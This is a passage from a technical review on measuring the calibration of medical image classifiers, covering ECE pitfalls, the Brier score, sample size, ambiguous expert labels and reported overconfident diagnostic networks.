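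Tschandl and colleagues simulated this kind of triage for skin cancer, using 1,521 photographs that 93 high-risk patients had taken of 596 suspicious lesions on their own skin. The network's sensitivity was only 58.7% on single images, but most lesions appeared in several photographs. Sensitivity per patient was 95.2% and specificity was 59.2%, so the software could have cleared more than half of the cancer-free patients. The sample had few malignant lesions and no melanomas, the cancer a clinic would least want to miss. Tschandl and colleagues also left open where the cut-off should be.

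The evidence from breast screening is much larger. In 2022, Leibig and a different group of colleagues published *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 1.2 million past examinations from eight German screening sites. They used radiologists' recorded decisions to simulate a system in which software decided the examinations it confidently classified as normal or suspicious and left the rest to a radiologist. At two sites not involved in development, the network alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, which was less accurate than the average radiologist. The combination had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and a specificity 1.0 point higher. The software correctly identified 63% of examinations as normal.

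The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed software of this type in routine screening. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The software tagged examinations as normal if it rated them unsuspicious. If it rated an examination highly suspicious but the radiologist judged it normal, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% after adjustment. The recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

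In PRAIM, the software needed two well-placed cut-offs, one for the normal tag and one for the alert. Radiologists did not have to interpret a probability, so rescaling the scores and moving the cut-offs to match would not have changed the tags or alerts. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and their choices may explain part of the difference in detection, although the researchers adjusted for this. PRAIM did not test fully automatic clearing, because radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal.

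## Measuring calibration on a clinical test set

To find out whether a network's scores work as probabilities, researchers have to compare them with the diagnoses of patients the network has not seen. The five steps are choosing the test patients, keeping each patient's images together, drawing a reliability diagram, computing summary measures, and putting intervals on the results. Researchers often skip this calibration check. The review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* found that, among articles that tested an early warning model on new patients, 82% reported a measure of discrimination but only 18% assessed calibration.

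### Choosing the test patients

The test patients should resemble those the clinic will see. According to the guide to calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, the usual diagrams and summary statistics aren't meaningful if the test data don't reflect the model's real use. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* suggests, as a first check, comparing the mix of cases and the share of patients with the disease in the development and test data.

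Many test sets have a much higher prevalence of disease than the clinic, which can make a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated for a screening programme in which 10% of people have the disease, and a researcher tests it on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. By the prior-odds formula, 79% of the test patients to whom the network assigns a disease probability of 0.30 will have the disease, so its scores will look far too low even though they are right for the programme. The researcher can avoid this by testing consecutive patients from the programme, or correct for it by giving each healthy patient nine times the weight of a diseased one.

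The test set must also exclude any image that developers used to fit the network's parameters, choose its threshold or recalibrate its scores, along with any other image of the same patients. BreakHis, a public collection of microscope images of breast tumours, contains 7,909 images from only 82 patients. If some of a patient's images are in the training set and others are in the test set, the network can do well by recognising that patient's tissue, and its confidence will look more justified than it would be for a new patient. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* (Nayak and Panicker, 2026) therefore splits this collection by patient.

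Even after a clean split, several images of one patient are not independent evidence. If each patient contributes $m$ images, and the errors on two images of the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ images carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. BreakHis has an average of 96 images per patient. With a correlation of only 0.1, its 7,909 images are worth about 750.

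### Drawing the reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts patients into bins by score, usually ten of equal width, and plots one point per bin. The horizontal axis is the average score in the bin. The vertical axis is the share of patients in the bin who have the disease if the scores are disease probabilities, or the share of correct diagnoses if they are top-label confidences. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and a point below the diagonal means that the scores in that bin are too high on average.

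Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, each from a different patient, and its top-label confidences fall into three bins.

| Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | 95% interval for share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, so the network appears overconfident. The intervals support this for the two larger bins, but the interval for the smallest bin includes 0.65, so chance could explain the gap there.

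A reliability diagram is hard to interpret without the number of patients in each bin. Nayak and Panicker checked these numbers for every network they tested and discussed the sparse bins where they thought it mattered. But they left out the histograms to save space, so readers can't see which points depend on only a few images.

Binning also hides differences in calibration within each bin. The review of early warning scores instead recommends a smoothed curve, which estimates the disease rate at each score from the patients with the nearest scores. Only four of the articles it covered (5%) showed a calibration plot.

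### Expected calibration error

The ECE reduces the diagram to one number. With $N$ patients in total and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$, it is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

For the 1,000 images above, this gives

$$0.6\times0.05+0.25\times0.09+0.15\times0.05=0.06.$$

An ECE of 0.06 means that the network's confidence differs from its accuracy by six percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a network that was underconfident by the same amounts would also have an ECE of 0.06.

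Papers use "ECE" for two different quantities. Guo and colleagues computed it from top-label confidence, as in this example. Nayak and Panicker computed it from the probability of malignancy, which they compared with the share of malignant cases in each bin. The two can differ greatly. The network that was right about 80 of its 100 "diseased" calls and all 100 "healthy" ones, always with a top-label confidence of 0.9, has an ECE of zero when computed from top-label confidence and 0.10 when computed from the disease probability. A doctor who has to act on the disease probability needs the second figure.

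### Intercept, slope, Brier score and log-loss

Other measures detect errors that the ECE misses or combines. The table shows their values for the hypothetical networks A and B, which rank 1,000 patients identically, and for a network that gives every patient a disease probability of 0.27, the prevalence in that group.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | 0.27 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
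| ECE (disease probability) | 0 | 0.102 | 0 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.47 | undefined |
| Brier score | 0.1085 | 0.1247 | 0.1971 |
| Log-loss | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.583 |

Network B's scores are too high on average (0.32, while 27% of the patients have the disease), so the intercept is negative. They are also too extreme, so the slope is well below 1.

Together, the calibration slope and intercept can help identify the cause of miscalibration. Balanced class weights at a prevalence of 27% multiply every patient's predicted odds by 2.70. In an otherwise perfectly calibrated network, that would leave the slope at 1 and move the intercept to −0.99, the negative natural logarithm of 2.70. Logits twice as large as they should be, which can result from long training, would give a slope of 0.5.

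The calibration slope is easy to overinterpret when reported alone. Stevens and Poppe, in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, reviewed 40 papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A network that predicts twice the true odds of disease for every patient has a perfect slope of 1, and the error appears only in the intercept, which is −0.69. Even together, the slope and intercept do not replace the reliability diagram.

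The Brier score is the average squared difference between the disease probability $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. If patients fall into groups that share a score $s_k$, and $o_k$ is the share of group $k$ with the disease, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2+\bar{o}(1-\bar{o}),$$

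where $\bar{o}$ is the prevalence. The leading sum measures miscalibration. The sum after the minus sign measures how far the groups' disease rates differ from the average, so it rewards a network for separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The last part depends only on the prevalence.

For networks A and B, the prevalence part is 0.1971 and the separation part is 0.0886. Network A has no miscalibration, so its Brier score is the difference, 0.1085. Network B's miscalibration adds 0.0162. The network that gives everyone 0.27 has a separation part of zero, so its score is 0.1971. This useless network has the same ECE as network A but a worse Brier score.

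A Brier score is hard to judge without the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a network that gave everyone a disease probability of 0.006 would have a Brier score of about 0.006. That looks much better than network A's 0.1085, but the network would not distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. The score to beat is always $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, which a network would get by assigning the prevalence $\bar{o}$ to every patient.

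Log-loss, which most classifiers minimise in training, also combines calibration and discrimination, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a network gives a diseased patient a 0.001 probability of disease, that patient's contribution is 0.998 to the Brier score and 6.9 to the log-loss. At 0.00001, the Brier contribution hardly changes, but the log-loss contribution rises to 11.5. This makes log-loss useful for systems that clear patients without human review, where the difference between those two probabilities matters. It also makes the average unstable, because a single wrong label among thousands of cleared patients can shift it noticeably.

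### How the ECE misleads

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argues that the expected calibration error (ECE) has "numerous pathologies" and that researchers cannot properly evaluate recalibration methods with it. Three problems matter most in a clinic.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose a model assigns 100 patients a disease probability of 0.62 and 52 of them have the disease, and it assigns another 100 a probability of 0.68 and 78 of them have it. With a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average score is 0.65 and 65% of the patients have the disease, so the ECE is zero. If a boundary at 0.65 separates the two groups, each has a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. The University of Washington's *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* defines the ECE without bins, as the average gap over all the values a score takes. The binned ECE estimates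 this quantity, and it can be too small when wide bins let opposite errors cancel.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because they contain few patients. The ECE adds up absolute values, so chance deviations never cancel between bins. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, the gap in a bin of $n$ patients with disease probability $p$ averages roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With ten equally filled bins spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 100 patients, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.01 on 10,000. Five bins would lower the figure for 100 patients to about 0.07. *Deep Learning for the Detection of Corneal Perforation* used five bins for this reason. Each of its test sets had 30 patients, four or five of them with a perforated cornea, so even five bins held only six patients each on average, too few to measure a disease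 rate.

Many analysts use bins with equal numbers of patients instead of equal widths, which avoids nearly empty bins. In *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology*, Poyrazer and Erten (2026) used both methods on 1,804 thyroid cell images and got almost the same results, but the two methods may not agree on other datasets. An ECE from ten bins in one paper is also not directly comparable with an ECE from 15 bins in another.

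The third problem is specific to rare diseases. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 100 get a disease probability of 0.9. Only 30 of those 100 are diseased, and everyone else's score is perfectly calibrated. For the 100 people the gap is 0.60, but they make up 1% of the total, so the ECE is

$$0.01\times0.60=0.006.$$

If a network gives 100 of 10,000 test patients a 90% chance of disease and only 30 of them have it, the error adds just 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 to the expected calibration error. The network would look almost perfectly calibrated if its other predictions were well calibrated. Yet those 100 patients might include everyone it would flag at a threshold of 0.5, and 70% of them would be told they had a 90% chance of a disease they don't have. The Brier score is no better at detecting this error, which raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036.

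A worse network could have the same ECE. In a screening programme where 600 of 100,000 women have breast cancer, a network that gave every woman a disease probability of zero would have an ECE of 0.006. However, it would miss every cancer, and its log-loss would be infinite.

One remedy is to compute the error separately for the patients the clinic will act on. Among the 100 flagged people, the ECE is 0.60. Some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and would also be 0.60 here. In a small test set, however, the largest gap often comes from the bin with the fewest patients. Poyrazer and Erten calculated a separate ECE for the "suspicious" category of thyroid samples, the hardest to classify. Their best-calibrated network had an ECE of 0.041 in that category, compared with 0.025 overall.

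### Intervals and the number of cases

A calibration figure, like an accuracy, needs a confidence interval because it is estimated from a limited sample of patients. The usual method is the bootstrap. The analyst draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, computes the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The analyst must draw each patient with all their images, because drawing images individually would treat images from the same patient as independent and make the interval too narrow. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, among other studies, gives intervals for both the ECE and the Brier score.

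The bootstrap does not remove the ECE's upward bias, and each resample adds more chance variation. A simulation can estimate the size of the bias. The analyst keeps the network's scores, replaces each patient's diagnosis with a random one drawn at the probability the network gave, and computes the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of values that a perfectly calibrated network would produce on those patients. If the observed ECE lies inside that range, the test has not detected any miscalibration, though the test set may have been too small to detect it.

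The best-known rule for sample size is based on the number of patients with the disease rather than the total number of patients. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. At a prevalence of 27%, a study would need about 740 patients to include 200 with the disease. A breast screening study, with a prevalence of 0.6%, would need about 33,000 women.

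These numbers give only a rough estimate of calibration. When a disease is rare, a study with 100 cases can estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20%, and one with 200 cases to within about 15%. A single point on the reliability diagram can require more patients than that. To measure a disease rate of 80% to within five percentage points, a study needs about 250 patients with scores near 0.80, and a study with 740 patients in total may have far fewer in that range.

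Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found simulation more reliable than rules of thumb for choosing a sample size. Their approach starts from the precision the researcher wants. In a related conference abstract, *Simulation-based sample size calculations for studies externally validating a prediction model*, they list the prevalence, the spread of predicted risks and the total number of patients among the factors they studied. The spread matters greatly for a neural network. If the network gives nearly everyone a score below 0.01 or above 0.99, even a very large test set provides little information about calibration at a score of 0.40.

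### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

All of these measures require a correct diagnosis for every test patient. Where a biopsy or later follow-up provides one, the analyst should use it. Many image collections have only the opinions of experts. When the experts disagree, the collections' owners usually choose the diagnosis by majority vote.

Majority voting discards disagreement among the labelers, which can change which network appears better calibrated. Suppose that for each of 100 skin lesions, 70% of dermatologists would say melanoma and 30% would say mole. A majority vote labels all 100 as melanoma. A network that gives each lesion a melanoma probability of 0.98 has an ECE of 0.02, and one that gives each a probability of 0.70 has an ECE of 0.30. If the analyst compares the scores with the opinion of one randomly chosen dermatologist per lesion, the ECEs become 0.28 and 0, respectively.

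Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* by comparing the ordinary ECE, computed from majority labels, with what they call the "true-label" ECE. For the true-label ECE, they drew one label per image at random in proportion to the experts' opinions, computed the ECE with 15 bins, and averaged the result over 100 draws.

The first experiment used artificial data in three clusters. In two of them everyone agreed on the label, and in the middle one 70% of the opinions favoured one class and 30% another. Applying temperature scaling to a small network trained on the majority labels lowered the ordinary ECE from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the true-label ECE from 0.063 to 0.096. Someone who looked only at the ordinary ECE would have concluded that the correction had worked. The majority labels in the middle cluster were always the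 same, so the fitted divisor, or temperature, was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence there when it should have lowered it.

They fix this by fitting the temperature to the spread of opinions rather than the majority label. They tested it on CIFAR-10H, a set of small everyday photographs with about 51 human labels each, and on two collections of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. The table gives the true-label ECE for several networks.

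| Images and network | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.098 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.346 | 0.223 | 0.051 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 0.376 | 0.247 | 0.033 |

Unlike in the artificial example, ordinary temperature scaling reduced calibration error in all five cases, but most of the error remained. More flexible corrections did no better when Tao and colleagues fitted them to majority labels. On ISIC 2019, a correction that adjusts classes both separately and in combination left EfficientNet-B4 with a calibration error of 0.200, slightly higher than with temperature scaling.

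On CIFAR-10H, the remedy worked as well with one randomly chosen opinion per image as with all 51, and about 250 images were enough to bring the error below 0.02. A hospital can therefore use this method if it records which reader gave which label, but not if it stores only the final vote. Tao and colleagues also offer a version that needs only majority labels, because it estimates the disagreement from the network's confidence. It halved the remaining error for EfficientNet-B4 on ISIC 2019 but reduced it only from 0.170 to 0.155 for the other network.

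The skin results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the dermatologists were simulated. For each ISIC image, the researchers drew nine opinions using fixed rates at which readers confuse one condition with another, and agreement averaged 75%. An obvious melanoma was therefore as likely to cause disagreement as a doubtful one. The same process generated the opinions for fitting and for testing, which favours methods that learn from those opinions. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and suggest repeating the work on chest X-ray collections in which several radiologists have read each image.

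A score that matches the spread of opinions predicts what a randomly chosen dermatologist would say about the photograph, which may differ from the result of a biopsy. Among lesions that 70% of dermatologists call melanoma, the true share of melanomas might be 50% or 90%. Matching the opinions makes sense when expert judgement is the only standard available, as with many findings on chest X-rays. When another standard is available, matching the opinions can calibrate the network to the experts' shared mistakes.

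Plain labelling errors, where a correct answer exists but the label is wrong, need a different treatment. Penso gives the example of errors made by software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and found that calibration methods are more sensitive to such errors than training is. For example, if 10% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a network that is correct 99% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 will appear to be correct only 89% of the time. An analyst who trusts the labels will call the network overconfident and lower confidence scores that were right. Penso's method first estimates the pattern of labelling errors, then accounts for it in the calibration.

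### Is an ECE below 0.05 good enough?

Some medical papers treat an ECE of 0.05 as the upper limit for a well-calibrated network. Poyrazer and Erten write that no universal threshold exists but that values below 0.05 have served as a practical benchmark in medical imaging. They cite the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who compared networks on general image and text datasets. Those experiments didn't involve patients or account for the harm of a wrong diagnosis, so they can't justify a clinical limit.

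*A Hierarchical Deep Learning Architecture for Diagnosing Retinal Diseases* reports an ECE of 2.1%, below the 5% threshold it describes as "commonly accepted in medical literature". It attributes the low ECE to tuning the decision threshold for each disease, which it ranks above temperature scaling as a way to reduce ECE. But changing a decision threshold affects the diagnosis, not the predicted probability of disease. The comparison with temperature scaling makes sense only if the researchers measured accuracy from the tuned diagnoses, and in that case the 2.1% does not show that the probabilities are well calibrated.

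Other papers reach a similar conclusion without naming a limit. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* calls a model with a calibration error of 0.04 fundamentally good because predictions and outcomes differ by 4% on average. *NeuroCon-AutismNet*, an autism screening system, also has an ECE of 0.04, and its developers call it well calibrated. That result comes from a synthetic evaluation, and its interval of 0.031 to 0.051 would not clearly meet a limit of 0.05. The developers add that a significance test found no departure from perfect calibration (p = 0.45), but a sample too small to reveal a departure can give the same result.

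No clinical argument supports a limit of 0.05 in particular. The network that gives every woman a cancer probability of zero passes easily, with an average error of 0.006, while a perfectly calibrated network tested on 100 patients would often fail. An average error of 0.05 may be harmless if the clinic acts only on disease probabilities above 0.50 and few patients have scores near that. But if a programme recalls everyone above 0.05, the same average error could mean that it sends home patients with twice the acceptable risk.

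A clinic can base a more useful requirement on its own threshold. If it recalls patients who score above 0.05, it might require that 4% to 6% of patients who score near 0.05 have the disease. Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 patients with scores near 0.05, regardless of the test set's total size.

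## Reported cases of overconfident diagnosis

Researchers call a diagnostic network overconfident for three reasons. Its confidence scores may be too high on average. It may give one patient the wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 0.99, even if its scores are accurate on average. Or it may confidently name a disease from its training set when the image shows something outside that set. The ECE measures only the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so claims about individual errors or unfamiliar diseases need separate evidence.

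### Scores that are too high on average

An April 2026 comparison by Poyrazer and Erten gives a clear example of average overconfidence. They tested four networks on thyroid cytology, in which a specialist examines cells drawn from a lump in the thyroid with a fine needle. They used 1,804 images, one per patient, of which 482 were benign, 541 suspicious and 781 malignant. Three of the networks had learned from everyday photographs, and the fourth, Google's MedSigLIP, from tens of millions of medical images paired with text. Poyrazer and Erten kept all the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so the comparison mainly tests what each network had learned beforehand.

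| Network | Macro-F1 | ECE | Average entropy, suspicious cases | Suspicious cases called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.836 | 0.025 | 0.470 | 15 of 541 |
| ResNet50 | 0.829 | 0.044 | 0.445 | 19 of 541 |
| EfficientNet | 0.845 | 0.052 | 0.387 | 17 of 541 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.817 | 0.082 | 0.364 | 23 of 541 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the three categories. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its score over the categories, and it is zero when one category gets the entire score.

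The reliability diagrams show that the Vision Transformer was substantially overconfident, especially in the middle of the confidence scale, where EfficientNet and ResNet50 were moderately overconfident. MedSigLIP stayed close to the diagonal. With this many images, a perfectly calibrated network could have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, so most of MedSigLIP's error may be noise, but most of the Vision Transformer's cannot be. A laboratory that chose the network with the highest macro-F1 would have picked EfficientNet, whose lead over MedSigLIP could be due to chance and whose calibration error was twice as large.

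All the images came from one type of microscope and one staining method. MedSigLIP received larger images (448 by 448 pixels, against 224 by 224 for the others), so its pretraining may not be the only reason for its better calibration. The confidence refers to the category, so a confidence of 0.95 in "suspicious" does not mean a 95% chance of cancer. Between 60% and 75% of patients in that category have a malignant tumour.

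A September 2026 evaluation of breast cancer networks is harder to interpret. Nayak and Panicker tested five networks on the BreakHis microscope images, 10,000 small patches of breast tissue from another collection, and BUSI, a set of 780 breast ultrasound images. They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) from the predicted probability of malignancy, using ten bins.

| Network | BreakHis | Tissue patches | Ultrasound |
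|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Small network trained from scratch | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| VGG16 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.053 |

ResNet50 was the best calibrated of the five networks on BreakHis but the second worst on the tissue patches. Every network had its highest ECE on ultrasound. The ultrasound figures are weak evidence of miscalibration, though, because Nayak and Panicker held out 30% of each collection for this test, which leaves only about 234 ultrasound images. With that few images, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 0.065 if its scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

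For the calibration test, Nayak and Panicker used a shorter training schedule and kept the pretrained layers fixed. They didn't test the networks that produced the paper's best accuracies, such as the 97.88% that DenseNet121 reached on tissue patches. Longer training can make a network more overconfident, so those networks may be worse calibrated than the ones tested. Nayak and Panicker also don't report whether the networks' scores were too high or too low.

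In their results for simpler models on tabular data, such as cell measurements and patient records, single decision trees had ECEs between 0.080 and 0.115, and logistic regression had ECEs between 0.002 and 0.032. The data differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but poor calibration is clearly not limited to deep networks.

Lilli, Giarnieri and Scardapane (2021), in *A Calibrated Multiexit Neural Network for Detecting Urothelial Cancer Cells*, trained networks to recognise abnormal cells in urine samples from 60 patients. A standard VGG-16 network, a design from 2014, classified 86.6% of the test images correctly with an ECE of 4.8%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.3%. When they trained the same network with focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, the ECE was 1.5% without scaling. This network was sometimes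 overconfident and sometimes underconfident when its confidence was low.

Lilli and colleagues also built their own network, which combines predictions from several depths. With focal loss it was more accurate (89.9%) but had an ECE of 9.0%, which they attribute to a number of predictions made with medium confidence. Since the network was right about nine times out of ten, these confidence scores were probably too low, which would make it underconfident.

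### Newer networks on everyday and medical images

The best evidence that deep learning classifiers are not always overconfident comes from a 2025 study by Hekler and colleagues. They compared three older networks (ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, then checked whether the results held for medical images. They computed the ECE from top-label confidence, in 15 bins with equal numbers of images. On ImageNet, the older networks were overconfident and the newer ones were underconfident.

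Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021, so ConvNeXt went from being the worse calibrated of the two to the better. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible corrections, worked even better on ImageNet.

Underconfidence was useful on damaged images. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. As the images got worse, the older networks' ECE rose but the newer networks' ECE fell. A hypothetical case based on ConvNeXt shows why. The network is right about 86% of the time, and if its whole calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence is about 77%. Suppose blur lowers accuracy to 78% and average confidence to 75%, which shrinks the gap from nine percentage points to three. If someone had first corrected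 the scores so that average confidence was also 86%, the same drops would leave accuracy at 78% and average confidence at 84%, making the network overconfident by six points.

At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the newer networks' ECE before temperature scaling was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while the older networks' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

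For the medical tests, Hekler and colleagues used four public collections.

| Collection | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound (BUSI) | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Dermoscopy (HAM10000) | 10,015 | Seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion |
| Retinal optical coherence tomography (OCT) | 109,309 | Four retinal diagnoses |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

Dermoscopy images are magnified photographs of the skin, and OCT produces cross-sections of the retina. Hekler and colleagues started with two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, the Vision Transformer and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced each network's last layer, trained that layer alone, and then trained the whole network with smaller adjustments to the early layers. Many medical groups train networks this way.

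On all four collections, the convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the Vision Transformer. On ImageNet, by contrast, ConvNeXt had more than twice the Vision Transformer's calibration error. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they detect local patterns at several scales, but did not test this explanation.

Other medical results support the pattern only in part. In the thyroid comparison, the Vision Transformer was the worst calibrated, but the best calibrated model, MedSigLIP, is also a transformer. MedSigLIP may have done better because it learned from medical images. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) found that Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, had the lowest ECE (0.004) on cervical cells, although all nine networks tested were between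 0.004 and 0.010 after temperature scaling. A hospital should ask for calibration results on the kind of image it will use rather than reject a network just because it is a transformer.

Recalibration worked about as well on dermoscopy images as on ImageNet, but less well on ultrasound, OCT and X-ray images. On the medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, and the flexible corrections that had done best on ImageNet lost their advantage. A shortage of images can't fully explain this. Flexible corrections need many images to fit, and the ultrasound collection has only 780 in total, but the OCT collection has more than 100,000.

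Hekler and colleagues also damaged the dermoscopy images in 15 ways, again at five levels. Some changes were general, such as noise, blur and altered brightness. Others imitated faults in clinical photographs, such as black corners or characters printed on the image. This time ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and calibration declined least, but ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. Further training on a few thousand medical images had removed the resilience that the newer networks showed on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that this resilience came from extensive training on similar photographs rather than from the networks' design.

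Hekler and colleagues do not report whether the medical networks were overconfident or underconfident, but this result gives a hint. If the networks had been markedly underconfident on clean dermoscopy images, mild damage to the images should have lowered their ECE, as it did on ImageNet. Their ECE rose instead, which suggests that they were close to calibrated or already overconfident. Newer networks are well documented to be underconfident on web photographs, but diagnostic networks built from them may not be.

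Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling where reliable calibration matters. But in their own tests, scaling raised the ECE of both ConvNeXt and EVA on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them.

### Individual errors at high confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated network will be wrong in about 100 of every 10,000 diagnoses it makes at a confidence of 0.99. A clinic that refers only low-confidence cases to a doctor will not catch those errors.

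Albzour and Lam's results on cervical cells show that networks with similar accuracy and low ECEs can differ greatly in how many of their errors have high confidence. They trained nine networks to sort 4,049 images of single cells into five types. To measure how well confidence separates errors from correct diagnoses, they ranked the images by top-label confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

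| Network | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 98.2% | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 | 96.8% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.104 |
| EfficientFormerV2-S0 | 96.8% | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.147 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.3% | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.255 |

ResNet50 and EfficientFormerV2-S0 each misclassified about 130 of the 4,049 images. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would be 3.2% at every share of images retained, and the AURC would be 0.032. If every error had lower confidence than every correct diagnosis, the AURC would be about 0.0005. ResNet50's AURC is close to this ideal value, but EfficientFormerV2-S0's is roughly midway between ideal and random. Many of EfficientFormerV2-S0's errors must therefore have had higher confidence than large numbers of correct diagnoses, which an ECE of 0.010 does not show.

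Albzour and Lam say that EfficientNet-B0 also ranks its cases unreliably, but the same calculation doesn't support that. Because it makes far more errors, its AURC would be 0.087 with a random ranking and 0.004 with an ideal one. Its actual AURC of 0.015 is about as close to ideal as ResNet50's. More of EfficientNet-B0's cases need referral because it is less accurate, whereas EfficientFormerV2-S0 is poor at identifying which cases to refer.

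The ECEs in this study are probably too low. For each test group, Albzour and Lam fitted the temperature partly on predictions for the same images by networks from other training runs. They then kept whichever scores, scaled or unscaled, had the lower ECE on that test group. Cells cut from the same microscope image could also appear in both the training and test data. Albzour and Lam acknowledge these problems and call the calibration figures exploratory.

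Studies can also count confident errors directly. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022), a review of 22 studies from 2016 to 2021, describes one by Mobiny and colleagues on eight types of skin lesion. That study set a limit on uncertainty and sorted the diagnoses into four groups by whether they were correct and whether they were certain. A system that refers only uncertain cases to a doctor would miss the diagnoses that were incorrect but certain. A stricter limit reduces the number of these errors but also refers more correct diagnoses, so the count means little unless a study also reports how many cases it would refer.

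Results in the reviewed studies differ on how well uncertainty identifies errors. On OCT scans of the retina, scores for false positives varied more over repeated runs than scores for true positives, which would help a clinic find the false positives. On breast cancer slides, Monte Carlo dropout ranked cases no better than the ordinary softmax score. Kurz and colleagues found that the studies used such different measures that even two papers from the same group could not be compared.

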